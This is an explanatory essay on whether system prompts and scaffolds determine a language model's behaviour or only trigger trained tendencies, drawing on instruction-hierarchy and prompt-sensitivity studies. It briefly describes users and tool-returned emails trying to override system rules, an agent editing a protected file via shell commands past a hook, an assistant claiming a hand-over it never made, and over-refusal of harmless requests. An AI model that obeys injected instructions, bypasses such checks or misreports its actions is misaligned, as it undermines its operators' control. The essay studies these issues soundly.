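# Do system prompts and scaffolds specify AI behaviour, or trigger capacities already in the weights?

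## System prompts, scaffolds and weights: what each part does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The behaviour of chatbots, coding agents and customer-service assistants that run on such models depends on the model's weights, its context and the scaffold around it. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn any input text into those probabilities. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next piece. The most important part of the context is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or company places before the conversation and marks as coming from them. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software that supplies the model with context, tools and memory and calls it in a loop.

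People who build and study AI systems disagree about what the prompt and the scaffold contribute. On the specification view, they determine what the system does, and the weights serve as a general-purpose interpreter. On the trigger view, the prompt and scaffold only set off capacities and tendencies that training left in the weights. The disagreement matters in practice because a company whose assistant misbehaves has to choose between rewriting the prompt, changing the scaffold and looking for a different model.

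### How a reply comes about

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer, its place in a fixed vocabulary. From the whole row of integers the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

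Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, $\tau$. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities, the software appends it to the row, and the network runs again on the longer row. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same steps in OpenAI's commercial coding agent, Codex, in which text is converted into integers, the model takes these in and produces new integers, and those are converted back into text.

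Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the user's message, $\theta$ for the weights and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the tokens of the reply. At a given temperature the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid s, u; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid s, u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Both $s$ and $\theta$ appear in every factor, so nobody can tell from a single reply how much each contributed. The formula also gives a distribution over replies, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

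The weights stay the same throughout a conversation. A chatbot can seem to remember what a customer wrote ten minutes ago because the software resends the conversation with every new message. Bolin explains that in Codex, each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the software replaces the history with a shorter version.

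In the model's actual input, $s$ and $u$ are parts of one sequence of integers, separated only by reserved tokens. OpenAI documents this format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message begins with an opening token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by the name of a role such as developer, user or tool. Another token closes this header, the content follows, and a final token ends the message. What most people would call the system prompt goes in the developer message, while OpenAI reserves the "system" role for information such as the date and the amount of reasoning.

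These role markers work only because of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" in any other format. Other model families mark the same roles with different sequences, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists model by model. In its experiment, changing only the role tag around a byte-identical passage changed how often models openly flagged an error. So a developer who writes a system prompt relies on weights already trained to treat text after one marker as instructions and text after another as a customer talking.

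### Where the weights come from

Developers make the weights in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust $\theta$ so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next, over an enormous body of text. They do this by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$, where the $x_t$ are the tokens of that text. The resulting network continues documents. Given a list of rules for a support assistant and a customer's question, it may answer the question, but it may equally well write another rule or invent a second customer, because documents continue in those ways too.

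Post-training turns the pretrained network into an assistant. Developers train the network on example conversations with role markers, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. They also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's rule should override a conflicting user request. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the competence of present-day agents to post-training, particularly to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

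Pretraining and post-training are not always sharply separated. The developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese family of models, used the models' role separator during pretraining, on data that included questions and answers. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the models had some ability to chat before post-training began.

### What the scaffold adds, and a running example

A model by itself produces only tokens. For it to look up an order or open a ticket, a program has to detect a tool request in the output, run the tool, add the result to the context and call the model again. The program repeats these steps until the output contains no tool request.

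The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled usage. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop, whereas Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the additional software that gives a model tools and memory. The distinction that matters to the dispute is between code and text, whatever each is called.

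Take a support assistant for an online shop, with this system prompt:

> You are the support assistant of an online shop. Answer in at most three sentences. Never discuss competitors. Pass billing disputes to a person.

The scaffold contains one tool, a hand-over function that opens a ticket for a human colleague. When a customer writes that the shop has charged her twice for one order, the scaffold joins the prompt, a short description of the tool and her message, and calls the model. The model outputs a hand-over request in a fixed format, with "double charge" as the reason. The scaffold detects the format, opens the ticket, adds a confirmation to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs two ordinary sentences, which the scaffold passes on to the customer.

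The computer runs the hand-over function exactly as programmed whenever the model requests it. The instruction "Pass billing disputes to a person" only changes the probability that the model makes that request. The model can write "I have passed your case to a colleague" without making the request, in which case no ticket exists. Anthropic similarly advises testers of a flight-booking agent to check the database for the reservation, regardless of the agent's closing message.

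Anthropic makes the same distinction for users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *How Claude remembers your project* describes users' files of standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. Users who need a guarantee can put the rule in settings, which the surrounding software enforces whatever the model produces, or in a hook, a command that this software runs at a set point in the loop.

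But code enforces a rule only in the cases it checks. A sample script in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* stops the agent's editing tools from changing a protected file, but according to the guide, the agent can still change the file with shell commands. The shop would have the same problem with each of its three rules.

| Instruction | What it leaves open | What code could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
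| At most three sentences | How long a sentence may run; whether a bulleted list counts as one | That no reply goes out with more than three full stops |
| Never discuss competitors | What to do when the customer names one and wants a price matched | That no reply contains a name from a fixed list |
| Pass billing disputes to a person | Whether a puzzled question about an invoice is already a dispute | That every hand-over request opens a ticket, and every message containing "charged twice" does too |

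The right-hand column always misses cases that the left-hand column covers. A list of names does not catch "that big American site", and a customer can dispute a bill without using any of the words the programmer thought of. The shop could have another model judge each message, but it would then be relying again on text that a model reads.

The prompt contains nothing about tone or honesty. Suppose a customer asks whether a late parcel will arrive before a birthday, and nobody at the shop can tell. The three rules allow the model either to admit that the shop doesn't know or to invent a comforting answer, so its reply depends on tendencies it acquired in training. OpenAI plans for such gaps. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its account of the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes a chain of command running from the company through developers to users. Within that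 chain, OpenAI distinguishes a small set of rules that nobody can override from a larger set of defaults, which apply unless an instruction displaces them.

Human readers also fill gaps, and Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how an agent should handle edge cases. Its sketch of tests for a support agent divides the work much as the table does. A second model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly, while code checks that the refund went through and did not exceed 100.

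### The two views

A defender of the specification view would compare the weights to the software that runs programs written in a programming language. Every program needs that software, but it is the same for all of them, and the code somebody wrote determines whether a program is a game or a spreadsheet. The best everyday evidence for this view is how differently one model behaves under two prompts. If the shop replaces its rules with the sample instruction in OpenAI's documentation, "Always respond in riddles", the assistant will treat the double-charged customer very differently, even though the weights $\theta$ are unchanged.

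Omitting a system prompt also has visible effects. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through the API, which does not apply the system prompt used in Anthropic's own apps. The answer included the names Claude and Anthropic but not the model version, which the apps' system prompt supplies. Changes to the scaffold can have much larger effects. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's accuracy at matching Chinese criminal cases to charges by 36.5 percentage points, to 50.0%, by rewriting only the scaffold.

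On the trigger view, a prompt activates abilities the model already has. The main evidence is how little the prompt contains. The shop's instructions are about two dozen words long and don't explain what a competitor is or how to calm an angry customer. Published prompts also rely on the model to fill in what they leave out. Willison points out that the Claude 4 prompt tells the model to watch for "red flags" in a user's message but never defines them.

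The best everyday evidence for the view that prompts trigger capacities already in the weights is that the same prompt works differently on different models. A network fresh from pretraining, given a shop's list of rules, may continue the list with a fourth rule. Finished products also differ, though less crudely. Bolin mentions that Codex ships with instructions written for particular models, and Anthropic lists prompt tuning among the tasks of moving to a new model. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes engineers at Google retesting an agent after a model upgrade, just as they do after changing a prompt or tool, because any of these changes can make the agent worse.

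Some failures also persist despite instructions. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a classic riddle altered to remove the puzzle, asking how it is possible that a surgeon who is "also the boy's father" cannot operate on his son. The model answered that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then added a hint from an older Claude prompt, to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, and the model still needed repeated prodding. This was one informal trial on a model from May 2025, and a better hint might have worked. Hebbar and colleagues report a larger result of the same kind. After scaffold changes stopped helping, further training of the weights raised their agent's score from 50.0% to 70.1%. They conclude that such training builds an intuition for the domain "that no prompt or scaffold can instil", but their numbers support only the weaker claim that their own search through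 scaffolds had stalled.

The distribution of replies, $p(y \mid s, u; \theta)$, depends on both the system prompt $s$ and the weights $\theta$. Running one model with two prompts shows the first dependence, and running two models with the same prompt shows the second. Each side favours one of these comparisons, but neither result is strong evidence against the other view. People who think prompts specify behaviour can accept that some models carry out a good specification badly. On the trigger view, different prompts can trigger different capacities in the weights without containing those capacities themselves.

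The answer can also differ from one behaviour to another. The prompt seems to specify the shop's three-sentence limit, since the number came from there and changing it to five would probably lead to longer replies. The assistant's courtesy seems to have been in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt. For billing disputes, the prompt names the category and assigns an action to it, but the model has to rely on its training to tell a dispute from a question about a bill.

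## What it means for a prompt to specify behaviour

To specify something can mean to set a standard for it or to determine what happens. An architect who specifies oak for a staircase sets a standard, and the staircase is wrong if the builder uses pine. The pins on a music box's cylinder specify a tune by determining which notes sound. The specification view needs this second sense because it is a claim about what determines behaviour. Some of its appeal probably comes from the first sense, in which almost any clear instruction specifies something. Computer scientists haven't settled on one meaning either. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, catalogued a range of overlapping meanings and found none that was both generally agreed and able to withstand close scrutiny.

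### Setting a standard

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, applies the architect's sense of specification to software. His example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. If a programmer uses that definition as a program's specification and the program returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the programmer changes the program. Now suppose someone finds the same program, doesn't know the language it is written in, and guesses from a few runs that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition is now a theory of the program, and may be false. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, the finder gives up the theory and leaves the program alone. The same outputs match the definition in both cases, so Turner distinguishes specification from theory by whether people revise the program or the definition after a mismatch.

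The sentence "The assistant answers in at most three sentences" could also appear in the shop's rules or in a reviewer's notes after a week of testing. If the assistant then writes five sentences, it has made a mistake under the shop's rules, but the same answer shows that the reviewer's note is wrong.

Unlike the note, the shop's rule has what Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, calls "correctness jurisdiction". A text can have this jurisdiction even when the system fails to conform to it. The entry gives the example of a phone app for blocking call centres that starts blocking the owner's own contacts. If the app's function were whatever it does, blocking contacts would be a new function, and nobody could call it a fault. Similarly, a five-sentence reply doesn't show that the shop's prompt fails to specify in the architect's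 sense, since the reply is wrong only because the shop set a limit of three.

The standard can also be mistaken. Suppose a customer asks whether a charger from a rival brand fits her phone, and the assistant declines to answer because of the rule about competitors. The assistant has followed the prompt, but the prompt misstates what the shop wanted. Turner allows for this. According to the encyclopedia, he regards his account as an idealisation, since people revise specifications that misstate their clients' intentions.

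In ordinary software development, the standard for a program's behaviour and the cause of that behaviour are usually separate documents. Programmers read the specification and write a program, and only the program runs. A system prompt is both standard and cause, because the words that set the shop's standard also go into the model as input. The shop could still separate the two by deleting the three-sentence rule from the prompt, keeping it in the file it uses for testing, and continuing to mark long replies as wrong.

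### Prompts as programs

A specification describes a result, and a program sets out how to reach it. In the encyclopedia's example, the specification of the call-blocking app requires it to check each incoming number against a blacklist. An algorithm gives the steps for doing this, and a program puts them into a language that a machine can execute. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required every step of an algorithm to be unambiguous for each case, and the mathematician A. A. Markov required instructions precise enough to leave no "arbitrary choice" in carrying them out. A program is also a standard for the machine that runs it, so it specifies in both senses.

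This is why defenders of the specification view find the comparison between prompts and programs attractive. Adorni and Grosso (2026), in *Natural Language Programming*, argue that prompts increasingly behave as "executable specifications". Their reason is that people put into prompts what programmers put into code: goals, constraints, ways of breaking a task into parts, and checks on the result. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Adorni and Grosso also make the large concession that prompts often express "partially underspecified intentions" that the user refines during a conversation.

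That concession matters little to somebody at a keyboard, who can reject a bad answer and ask again. It matters much more to the shop, whose prompt has to work for every customer who writes in, with nobody from the shop there to refine it. Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, instead treat the prompt as a sign and the model's processing and reply as an interpretation of it. On their account, the model, as the reader of the sign, contributes to the result.

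A prompt would have to meet four conditions to determine behaviour as a program does. First, it would be complete, settling every difference in behaviour the shop cares about for every message a customer might send. Second, paraphrasing it would leave behaviour unchanged. Third, anyone who added a line could predict the effects. Fourth, any competent model would behave the same way when given the same prompt.

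Programming languages meet the middle two conditions by definition. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, describes programs by what they do to the state of an abstract machine. Write $\langle P, \sigma\rangle \Downarrow \sigma'$ for "program $P$, started in state $\sigma$, ends in state $\sigma'$". Two programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent if they take every starting state to the same final state, however different their text. One rule then gives the effect of running $Q$ after $P$:

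$$\frac{\langle P,\sigma\rangle \Downarrow \sigma' \qquad \langle Q,\sigma'\rangle \Downarrow \sigma''}{\langle P;Q,\;\sigma\rangle \Downarrow \sigma''}$$

Someone who knows what each part does can work out what the whole does. Prompts need a looser version, because a model gives a probability distribution over replies. Let $A(u)$ be the set of replies to the message $u$ that the shop would accept. The quantity of interest is the probability that the reply falls in that set:

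$$q(s,u,\theta) = \sum_{y \in A(u)} p(y \mid s,u;\theta)$$

If the prompt $s$ fixed behaviour, $q$ would be close to 1 for every message. It would stay close to 1 if someone paraphrased $s$, added an unrelated line to it, or replaced the weights $\theta$ with those of another competent model.

### What prompts leave out

The shop's prompt leaves other cases open besides the late parcel. It has no rule about which language to use with a customer who writes in Spanish, or about what to do when a return takes six steps to explain and three sentences may be too few to help. The shop could add lines, but it would have to think of each case beforehand.

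Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens in such gaps. They took three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published, some from a language model asked to imagine failures, and some from mistakes in actual outputs. Three people reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept any that at least one reviewer considered important. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, with every requirement appearing equally often across the prompts. A script or a language model checked each output against each requirement, and the model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time on average.

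This design separates the two senses of "specify". Every requirement serves as a standard for judging outputs, whether or not the prompt states it, so the difference between the two conditions measures the causal effect of stating it. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7% of cases), and worst on requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). The figures depend on the researchers' list of requirements, and a list drawn more heavily from the models' mistakes would have produced lower ones.

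The shop's rule on billing disputes is conditional, and stating a requirement probably matters most when it is conditional. The assistant's courtesy is more like the format requirements that models meet without being told to. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers build such general habits into models in post-training.

They found that the models met 65.2% of the requirements collected from developers' own prompts even when those requirements were not stated. An assistant's behaviour can therefore match a line in its prompt even if the line makes little difference, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that the prompt is responsible. To learn whether the billing rule has any effect, the shop would have to remove it and count the hand-overs.

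### Adding lines and changing models

Lengthening a prompt to fill its gaps can make a model less likely to meet the requirements already in it. Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt stated a single requirement, outputs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few of the requirements conflicted, which would cause trouble for any reader, but compliance also fell for some that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. Turner's rule for sequences has no counterpart here, so somebody at the shop who adds "Greet the customer by name" can't work out from that line what will happen to the hand-overs.

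Lines in a prompt also affect whether outputs meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. With ten requirements per prompt, the rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. After conflicts between requirements were controlled for, the standard deviation was 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. The 0.8% is good evidence for the specification view, because it means that how often outputs meet a stated requirement hardly depends on the other requirements in the prompt, as long as none conflict with it.

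The two senses can diverge widely. Yang and colleagues wrote a search procedure that chose which requirements to state in the prompt, and scored it on how well outputs met all the requirements, including those left out. For product descriptions written by Llama 3.3, it cut the prompt from 303 tokens to 147 and raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 92.2%. The shorter prompt is a less complete description of the behaviour the developer wants, but it produced more of that behaviour.

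The remaining condition concerns other models. If "any competent interpreter" means any model that does what the prompt requires, the condition can't fail. A fairer test of competence is whether a model follows instructions given one at a time, and the models Yang and colleagues tested nearly always did. They still diverged on what the prompt left open. Between versions within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. It dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements the prompt omitted, almost twice the rate for stated ones. With the prompt unchanged, outputs from one version of GPT-4o were on average 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the previous version.

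All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well handle longer lists. But better models won't necessarily make prompts more complete. In this experiment o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, more than any other model. All the models received the same prompts, so the improvement must have come from the model.

### Changes of wording and format

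"Answer in at most three sentences" and "Keep every reply to three sentences or fewer" set the same standard, but whether they have the same effect is an empirical question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting, such as spacing and separators, of prompts that contained worked examples. They found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, a small open model from that year.

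Programs and prompts can both be sensitive to small changes in text. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one line of code can make a payroll program calculate the wrong pay. But a programmer can tell from the definition of the language that this change matters and that an extra blank line usually doesn't. Developers who write prompts have no such definition, so they have to test to find out which changes matter.

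In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a review of the use of language models as models of human thinking, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note that performance can still depend heavily on a prompt's wording and formatting. They also describe measurement problems that could exaggerate the effect. Models sometimes give an explanation when the experimenter wanted a choice from a fixed set of options. Some tests also score models by the probabilities they assign to particular words, and small variations in the input can substantially alter those probabilities.

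Automatic scoring could make a model's accuracy seem to depend on the prompt format when it does not. Suppose a model picks the right option on 80% of questions under two different formats. Under the first, it always answers with a bare letter. Under the second, it writes a full sentence a quarter of the time, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. A program that accepts only bare letters would score the model at 80% under the first format and 60% under the second, although it chose correctly just as often. A human reader, or a second model that judges the meaning of the reply, would score it at 80% under both.

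So part of the sensitivity in published figures may be an artefact of scoring. The size of that part depends on the test, and the argument applies less to the results of Yang and colleagues, whose checks tested whether an output met a requirement rather than looking for one fixed string. In their study, an automatic optimiser that received feedback on each requirement put the requirements into a more logical order and merged related ones. On the code-explanation task, this raised accuracy from 75.4% to 84.2% with a prompt of about the same length. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase, because the optimiser sometimes dropped requirements as well.

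An artefact of scoring can also be a real fault for the shop. If rewording the prompt leads the model to write "Please transfer this customer to billing" as an ordinary sentence, a human judge would accept that the model had recognised the dispute, but the scaffold would not open a ticket.

### Rules and their interpreters

An older objection applies even to a complete and well-tested prompt. In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing he is going on in the same way. His teacher can point to the earlier numbers, but they fit the pupil's way of going on as well as the teacher's.

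The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 version of the rule-following paradox. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both operations, so what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57? If you reply that you had a general rule in mind, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule just as easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the paradox in section 201: "no course of action could be determined by a rule".

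The shop has a mild form of this problem with the word "competitors". Its staff might wonder whether the word covers a second-hand marketplace, or a manufacturer that supplies the shop and also sells direct. If they defined it as "any company that sells goods we sell", they would then have to decide whether a customer who resells shoes at weekends is a company. Testing also leaves cases open, because a model that correctly passes on a thousand disputes might pass on every dispute, or only those below some sum larger than any in the tests.

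However, if this argument established the trigger view, it would also show that software doesn't determine what computers do, since Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the plus sign in a line of code as readily as a word in a prompt. Few people accept that conclusion. Comparing the weights to an interpreter also helps the specification view. Turner gives the example of the programming language Java, whose programs run on a virtual machine, a layer of software designed to make them behave the same way on any hardware. If needing an interpreter doesn't stop Java code from determining what happens, it shouldn't stop a prompt from specifying behaviour.

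This reply is correct but incomplete, because a programming language has a definition that is independent of any machine. Turner argues that it must. If the physical machine's behaviour settled what multiplication meant, a wiring fault could make 16 the correct value of 13 × 74, and no machine could ever malfunction. For the same reason, a defender of the specification view can't say that a prompt means whatever the model does in response. The meaning of "competitor" has to come from something else, most naturally from how people use the word. This fits Wittgenstein's own answer to the paradox, that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation and which shows in what people call following the rule and going against it. That practice gives the shop's prompt a standard, though a vague one in places, but whether a particular model conforms to it depends on the model's training.

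The analogy between prompts and programs also fails when instructions are missing. According to the encyclopedia's entry on computer science, the psychologists Zenon Pylyshyn and Philip Johnson-Laird valued programs because writing one requires filling in every detail needed to run it. If a program calls a function that nobody has written, an ordinary interpreter stops with an error. But if a shop's prompt has no rule about late parcels, a language model still gives the customer a fluent reply about the parcel, and the customer can't tell which parts of it the shop decided on.

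Programs and prompts also differ on Turner's question about which side people revise. When a Java program behaves differently on two machines, engineers look for the machine that departs from the definition and repair it. When a prompt works on one model and fails on its successor, the shop keeps its standard and rewrites the prompt, much as OpenAI ships different instructions with Codex for different models. The company that trains the model can instead adjust the weights until the model treats English instructions more as human readers would.

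## How closely models follow their system prompts

A company that trains a model to follow instructions also has to decide whose instructions take priority. The shop's prompt, for example, forbids talk of competitors, and a customer will eventually ask the assistant to ignore that rule.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should rank instructions by source and defer to the higher-ranked source whenever two conflict. The paper drew on a common comparison between language models and operating systems. An operating system runs its core code in kernel mode, with access to everything on the machine, and restricts what other programs can do. Wallace and colleagues argued that the language models of the time treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, so a sentence from a stranger had the same standing as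 the developer's rules.

The comparison is limited because a computer's processor enforces the ranking, so a program without the right privilege can't perform a forbidden operation however it's written. A language model has no such mechanism, so developers have to train the ranking into the weights. During reinforcement learning, they have to give a higher score to an answer that follows the developer's rule than to one that breaks it to give the user what she asked for.

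According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), documents such as the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 set out a chain of command for instructions, and developers now typically enforce it through dedicated training. If the training worked perfectly, a rule in the system prompt would still apply whatever the user typed. But the same paper describes models that internally give too much weight to the user's request.

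### When the user objects

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how often models keep a rule when a user asks them to break it. Each conflict test puts one rule in the system prompt and a conflicting request in the user's message. The rules forbid, for example, a word, a topic or the use of a tool, and one group bans discussing competitors, as the shop's rule does. A script marks each reply as a pass or a fail, with help from a language model where the rule concerns meaning. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each. On average, the models passed 96.6% of comparable tests without a conflict and 84.6% of the conflict tests.

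To see how much wording matters, they wrote 99 of these tests in three versions. The first states the rule directly. The second adds clauses to strengthen it, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The third also prescribes how the model should refuse, and a reply passes only if it follows the rule and gives the prescribed refusal.

| Model | Rule stated directly | With strengthening clauses | With a prescribed refusal as well |
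|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The average gain of 14.9 percentage points from the strengthening clauses is good evidence for the specification view, because only the text changed, not the weights. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret. McCauley and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models breaking the original rule more often, since the third version has two requirements. Suppose the shop adds, "If a customer asks about a competitor, reply 'I can only help with our own products.'" An assistant that politely declines in its own words would keep the rule about competitors but fail the test.

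So a developer can't assume that a stricter prompt will always make the model more obedient. The clauses in the second version support the existing rule, whereas the prescribed refusal is a new rule that the model can break separately. If the shop needs that exact sentence, it would do better to have the scaffold insert it.

The same additions also affect models very differently. The prescribed refusal lowered DeepSeek V3.1's score by 47.5 points and raised Qwen's by 11.4. In another part of the benchmark, the conflicting instruction sits inside material that a tool returns, such as an email or a product description. With no warning about such material in the system prompt, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite passed 31.0% and 31.6% of the tests. With a detailed warning, Grok passed 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. Since both models received the same warning and started from nearly the same score,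 the difference must come from the models.

Models follow some kinds of rule much better than others. They stayed within limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of tests but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%, although the second rule is simpler. They did slightly worse when the user's request broke the rule only by implication (83.1%) than when the user asked outright (85.8%). Many failures were partial. On topics the system prompt had ruled out, models more often gave part of what the user wanted than all of it.

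These scores come from single messages, so they don't measure whether a model keeps following its system prompt when a customer argues over several messages. The tested models are also not the newest. GPT 5.4 averaged 98.3% across all the tests where the system prompt and the user conflict, so the best current models may have little room to improve on this benchmark.

### Long lists of rules

Real system prompts contain many rules, while each test in IH-Benchmark has one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's average compliance fell from 98.7% with one requirement in the prompt to 85.0% with 19. The chance that a single reply meets all of them is much lower. If a model meets $n$ requirements at an average rate $\bar q$, and failures are independent, the probability of a perfect reply is at most

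$$\bar q^{\,n}$$

If a model met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time, and failures were independent, about 78% of its replies would meet them all. At a rate of 85.0%, fewer than 5% would. Failures probably cluster in the same difficult replies, which would raise both figures, and few customers send a message to which all 19 requirements apply. Still, a model can meet each requirement most of the time and rarely produce a reply that satisfies the whole prompt.

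McCauley and colleagues' prescribed refusal may be a small example of this, since it raised the number of demands from one to two. But the added demand was also of a different kind, so this isn't a clean test of whether the number of demands matters.

### Rules against habits

If prompts only trigger what a model learned in training, the model should have trouble with rules that contradict it. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a football shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a short commentary and names the winner. In one version a team scores by missing the net, and in another the lowest score wins. The counting is as easy as before, but the rules contradict what the model has read about football.

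Two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, got every game right under every set of rules. The others mostly did worse when the rules awarded points for misses. Average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 84.6% for a group of seven mid-priced models, and from 81% to 48% for Google's small Gemma 2 27B.

Gemma's other results are evidence against the idea that it fell back on ordinary football. Reversing which shots score and reversing which total wins both change the winner of every game that isn't a draw. About a quarter of the games would be draws, since each shot was equally likely to hit or miss, so a model that ignored either change would score about 25%. Gemma scored 78% when the lowest total won, almost as high as on the ordinary game. GPT-4.1 mini had the opposite pattern, with 100% when misses scored and 78% when the lowest total won. A general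 tendency to apply the ordinary rules would have lowered both models' scores under both changes. Albright and colleagues say that the errors don't establish a bias towards the real world and could be chance. They also put the rules in an ordinary prompt, so their results are about following instructions in general and are only indirect evidence about system prompts.

Developers of coding agents face the same problem. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, by Breunig and a co-author, compares the system prompts of six coding agents and finds that several repeat the same corrections. The prompts for Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini all tell the model to limit comments in its code, and those for Cursor, Claude Code and Kimi urge it, sometimes in capitals, to run tools in parallel. Breunig and his co-author call this "fighting the weights" and suggest that the models picked up the unwanted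 habits from public code and from training examples that use one tool at a time.

That guess is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check it. The repetition supports both views. Developers wouldn't need capitals if a plain request always worked, and they presumably wouldn't keep the lines if they had no effect. But some lines may be left over from older models, and only deleting them would show whether they still have an effect.

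Breunig and his co-author also ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code's scaffold with two different system prompts. With Claude Code's own prompt, the agent tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With the prompt from OpenAI's Codex, it read the documentation first and then wrote the solution once. The model and the surrounding code were the same in both cases, so the prompt determined how the agent worked. They also claim that the prompt determines whether an agent performs as well as its model allows. The experiment can't support that claim, because every combination of prompt and model solved all the problems in the sample.

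### Prompts in place of safety training

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals are a useful way to compare prompting with training. A small student experiment tested a model with little safety training, using system prompts that ranged from a few sentences to thirty lines of rules. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on toxic requests was within 5% of that of a related model with extra safety training. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the related model did, about half as many of the hardest ones and a fifth to a tenth as many in a broader set.

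A page-long system prompt seems to have achieved most of the effect of a round of safety training, with fewer refusals of harmless requests. But both models were very small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They were also built on different base networks, so the extra safety training wasn't the only difference between them. The safety-trained model was also a weak comparison, since it refused nearly all of the hardest harmless requests whatever its prompt. On larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding system prompts increased refusals of both toxic and harmless requests.

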